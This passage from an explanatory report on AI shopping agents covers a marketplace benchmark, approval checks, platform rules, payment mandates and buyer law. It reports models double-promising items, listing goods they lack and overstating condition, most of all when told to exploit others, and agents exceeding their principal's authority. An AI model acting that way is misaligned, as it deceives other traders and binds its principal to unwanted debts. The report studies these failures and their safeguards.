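With deadlines, committed deals (those with an accepted offer or a scheduled handover) rose from 1,457 to 1,921. Attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, although agents had instructions not to break any rules. The extra deals explain part of that rise, and would have brought the total to about 84 if the rate of attempts had stayed the same. But the rate also rose, from 7.8 to 9.9 attempts per hundred deals in which a tested agent was the seller.

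Every model made more of these attempts under deadlines, but some of the evidence on their effects is weak. Seller failures, nearly always double promises, affected 19 percent of the purchases that tested buyers completed, up from 14 percent. This rise narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it did not appear in the GPT-5.5 market. The researchers also ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once.

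An innocent instruction can lead Ana's agent to exceed its authority. If she adds that she needs the camera by Friday, for example, the agent has a stronger reason to bid in both auctions.

An order to exploit other traders raises a different problem. An agent that cheats because its principal told it to has not exceeded its authority in the ordinary sense, since the principal permitted the conduct even though the other traders and the platform did not. Here the honesty rules also stayed in the prompt, so the agents had conflicting instructions, and different models resolved the conflict in different ways. The next table shows the share of sellers' deals that the platform recorded as complete even though the item was missing or its condition was overstated.

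| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | With deadlines | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 11.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 13.8% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.5 barely changed its behaviour, while GPT-5.4 cheated in more than half of its deals. GPT-5.4-mini attempted 22 listings of items it did not have under both the ordinary and the exploitative instructions, and its recorded reasoning included nothing about who owned them. Those listings look like mistakes, and an instruction to be honest would not prevent them.

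Cheating appeared to raise average earnings from $20 to $33 per agent per week, mostly through sales of items the sellers never had. If every buyer who inspected an item had discovered the problem and refused to buy, the corresponding averages would have been $17.65 and $18.18. The original gain also depends on how the researchers treated a few items with very high recorded costs.

### What approving each deal would catch

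Suppose a person had to approve every deal before it became binding. Whether this would help depends on the failure:

| Failure | Would the person notice it? | What else could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A price above the limit | Yes | A fixed cap outside the model |
| A listing for an item the seller does not have | Yes, if they remember what they own | A check against a list of their belongings |
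| An overstated condition | Yes, if they read the listing | Photos of the actual item |
| Confirmation before delivery | Only if the request gives the delivery status | No confirmation until the item arrives |
| Private information in a message | Usually not, because the agent has already sent it | A filter on outgoing messages |
| One item promised to two buyers | Only if the request lists the other promise | Automatic reservation of the item |
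| Two cameras instead of one | Only if the request lists the other bid | A limit on the number of purchases |

Approval also depends on accurate information. In *BazaarBench*, buyers could inspect an item at a meeting, but the inspection tool returned the quality recorded with the listing without checking the item itself. Across all the markets, the researchers judged that buyers should have rejected 1,422 completed deals. In 1,407 of these, the inspection result had matched the seller's description. Under the exploitative instructions, inspections showed a lower quality than the seller had stated in 38 deals, and buyers cancelled 31 of them. The buyers were language models, but a person who saw the same false results would have had no better reason to refuse.

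Catching the second camera requires a rule that covers several bids at once. Let q be the number of cameras Ana wants, w the number her agent has already bought, and k the number of its standing bids that could still win. The agent may place another bid only if

w + k + 1 ≤ q

To limit her total spending, let S be the amount it has already spent, M the sum of the maximums on its standing bids, m the maximum it wants to enter next, and B her budget. The agent must also check that

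S + M + m ≤ B

Ana wants one camera, so q is 1. After the first bid, k is 1 and the agent cannot place the second. Her total budget of $100 would block it too, since two maximums of $100 add up to $200. A $100 cap on each bid alone would have allowed both.

This protection can make her less likely to get a camera. If she has an even chance of winning each auction, the rule lowers her chance of getting one from 75 to 50 percent. When the auctions end an hour apart, the agent can wait for the first result before bidding in the second, and her chance stays at 75 percent. When they end in the same minute, she has to choose between a higher chance of getting no camera and the risk of buying two. An auction site could spare her that choice by accepting a single bid that can win either camera but not both.

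### What platforms permit

eBay's current rule on outside agents took effect on February 20, 2026. As Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, shows by comparing the old and new wording, the user agreement already banned robots and other automated tools that lacked eBay's permission. The new version names "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

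Human review may therefore not be enough to make an agent acceptable. The clause bans automated access for any purpose unless the tool has eBay's permission, and the phrase about review describes one kind of banned tool. Ana could approve every bid and still break the agreement if her agent is a language-model bot without eBay's permission. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks 3rd-Party Agents, Eyes New Attribution Models* gives OpenAI as an example of a company with permission. eBay was a launch partner for OpenAI's Operator agent in 2025.

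eBay has applied the rule unevenly. Meta's Muse had recently lost access, but as of November 12, 2026 it sometimes still worked, Apetrei reports, and in some cases it sent people to other sites that copied eBay's listings. eBay did not explain why Muse had lost access. A spokesperson denied that there was a blanket ban, and said that eBay allowed some searching and navigation by agents and was talking to potential partners.

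Other sites have different rules for agents. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026 after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. Target allows agents in some cases, while Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to them.

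Depop, a second-hand clothing marketplace that eBay bought in 2026, will adopt nearly the same wording as eBay on January 1, 2027. *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver* (Morton, 2026) reports that the change applies only to Depop's US terms. Outside the US, Depop keeps an older ban on bots that does not mention buying agents.

Depop does permit software that lists one item on several marketplaces, which creates the same risk of selling it twice. Its terms make the seller responsible for removing the item promptly once it sells elsewhere, and for refunding the buyer if it sells in both places. Depop does not require anyone to review each sale.

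Agents can also cause problems for platforms without placing an order. Users of Muse could hold items on The RealReal, a consignment site for designer goods, by having the agent repeatedly add them to a shopping cart. The site allowed each addition, and the user had presumably asked for it, but the repeated additions kept one-of-a-kind items from other shoppers. The RealReal changed its bot controls after The Verge reported the problem.

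Bans are hard to enforce completely. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) reported on December 2 that some users were still finding ways around them. The platform may suspend the account of a user who does so, but any purchase the agent has completed probably still stands, because the seller agreed to sell the item and has no obvious reason to care what software placed the bid.

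### Signed permission to pay

Payment companies are trying to record an agent's authority in a form that others can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the buyer has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the money. Each can be closed, authorising one specific purchase, or open, setting limits for purchases the agent has yet to find.

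| | Ana is present | Ana is absent |
|---|---|---|
| What she signs about the goods | The finished order, such as this camera from this shop | Which shops and which items are acceptable |
| What she signs about the money | $81 from a particular card | A budget and the payment methods the agent may use |
| What the agent can decide later | Nothing about the terms | Which purchase to make within those limits |

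With Ana present, a purchase goes roughly like this, in the account that the payments company Eco gives of version 0.2:

1. Ana signs mandates for the finished order.
2. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds her payment details, which checks it and returns a credential for the payment.
3. The agent passes the credential and the checkout mandate to the shop.
4. The shop confirms that the order matches the one it created and takes the payment.
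5. Both sides receive receipts, which they can use as evidence in a dispute.

According to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for online orders, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. The shop signs its terms first, and the buyer's side then signs a document that includes the shop's signature. This prevents Ana from later claiming that the price was $71, or the shop from claiming that it was $91.

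Suppose Ana had signed an open mandate for one camera with a total budget of $100. After the first payment of $81, only $19 would remain, so the second payment should fail. The limit works only if whoever checks the budget can see both purchases. If the system compared each payment separately with $100, both would go through.

An auction creates a further problem because Ana becomes obliged to pay when her bid wins, before the payment is made. If the payment fails, the $84 stays in her account, but she still owes it to the seller. To prevent the debt, the auction site would have to check her mandate before accepting the bid. AP2 leaves the details of how goods are offered and ordered to other protocols, so it does not by itself determine whether the site makes this check.

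EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft of a shared framework that would let the companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer had authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that shops, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information. If Ana disputed the second camera now, her bank would see an ordinary $84 purchase.

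### Who owes the money

American law readily treats a program's bid as its user's own. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not fail merely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. Ana chose the agent, gave it access to her account and told it to bid, so she is very probably bound by both wins even though no person reviewed the bids.

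Ana would be in a somewhat better position with a human helper. Suppose she had sent her cousin to buy one camera and he had bought two. He had actual authority to buy only one, so Ana would owe for the second only if he had apparent authority, meaning that something she said or did gave the seller good reason to believe he could buy it for her. If she did not owe the money, the seller could usually claim against the cousin.

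Software does not fit this scheme. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, a computer program is a tool of the person who uses it and cannot be an agent in the legal sense. It therefore has no authority of its own to exceed, and the seller cannot sue it. Courts could still develop different rules for software that makes more of its own decisions, but Ana should not count on it.

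The electronic-transactions act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program. If Ana typed "2" instead of "1" while ordering from a shop's automated system, and the system gave her no chance to correct the error, she could cancel by acting promptly and returning the goods unused. The rule doesn't apply here because her own program made the error.

A court may also release someone from a mistaken contract if the other side had reason to know about the mistake. This could help if the agent bid $8,400 for a camera worth $84. It is less likely to help when the agent bid on items from two sellers, because each seller saw one ordinary bid and had no way of knowing about the other bid.

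Ana could try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but her contract may limit the developer's liability. If the auction site's own software were at fault, the site's terms would be another obstacle. eBay's agreement sends disputes with the company to arbitration and bars users from bringing them as a group, and existing users can no longer opt out, as Morton explains. Depop's new US terms will also require arbitration and include a similar bar on group claims. If a faulty bidding program overcharged 100,000 people by $3 each, few would find it worthwhile to bring a separate case.

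European buyers often have an easier way out. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a consumer who buys from a business online usually has 14 days after delivery to withdraw without giving a reason. The directive makes an exception for public auctions, but defines these as auctions that consumers can attend in person. Its preamble adds that online auction platforms open to consumers and traders do not count. Ana's rights to return the second camera would therefore depend on who sold it and how:

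| Seller of the second camera | Can Ana withdraw under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A business, in an online-only auction | Yes, within 14 days of delivery |
| A business, in an auction she could have attended in person | No, even if she bid online |
| A private person | No |

If both sellers were businesses, she could keep whichever camera she preferred and return the other, because the right to cancel does not depend on whether her agent exceeded its authority. She would normally have to pay the return postage, which works like the small deposit in the earlier discussion of final vetoes. American law gives buyers no general right to cancel an online purchase, so they have to rely on the seller's return policy.

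### The case for and against mandatory review

A platform or a legislator could go further than any of these rules and require a person to approve every purchase by an agent. The best argument for this is that a bid binds the principal and may be impossible to take back. A person also knows things that the agent does not. In Project Deal, for example, an agent bought a snowboard that its principal already owned. And when something goes wrong, a record of the person's approval shows whether the agent had authority.

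Whether a review pays for itself depends on how often it prevents a loss. Let e be the chance that a purchase is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer notices, L the loss and c the cost of the reviewer's time. A review is worthwhile if

e × d × L > c

Suppose one in fifty of Ana's agent's purchases is bad and loses her $60, and she catches four out of five bad purchases when she reviews them. Each review then saves her 96 cents on average and takes a minute, which she values at 50 cents, so it is worthwhile. If a bad purchase lost her only $10, a review would save 16 cents on average, and she should let the agent buy without one. A rule requiring her to review every purchase would include these smaller risks too. If she then started approving some requests without reading them and caught only three bad purchases in ten, reviewing purchases that could lose her $60 would save only 36 cents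 on average and would no longer be worthwhile either.

This calculation supports voluntary review but does not explain why anyone should force Ana to do it. The reason to require review is that agents can also harm other people. When an agent sells one charger to four buyers, most of the loss falls on the buyers, and the seller's principal may not think a minute of checking is worthwhile. Depop's refund rule is another way to give sellers the right incentive. A seller who has to repay every buyer will take whatever precautions cost less than the refunds, whether that means a review or software that reserves the item. However, refunds do not work against a seller who disappears with the money, or compensate a buyer who passed up another charger.

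Mandatory review also shuts agents out of auctions that move too fast for people. An advertiser cannot approve thousands of bids an hour, and almost no one can review a bid in five seconds. Lawmakers could count approval of a maximum or a budget as review. On eBay, for example, Ana enters a $100 maximum, and the software then places each bid without consulting her. An outside agent with the same limit would deserve the same treatment. If a platform treats its own software as reviewed but not a competitor's, the rule protects the platform's business more than its customers.

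A review requirement might not have stopped Ana from buying the second camera. She would have received two requests, each to bid up to $100 on a suitable camera, and she could sensibly have approved both because she expected to lose at least one. Before placing either bid, her agent needed to tell her in a single message that the auctions would end in the same minute and that bidding in both could leave her with two cameras.
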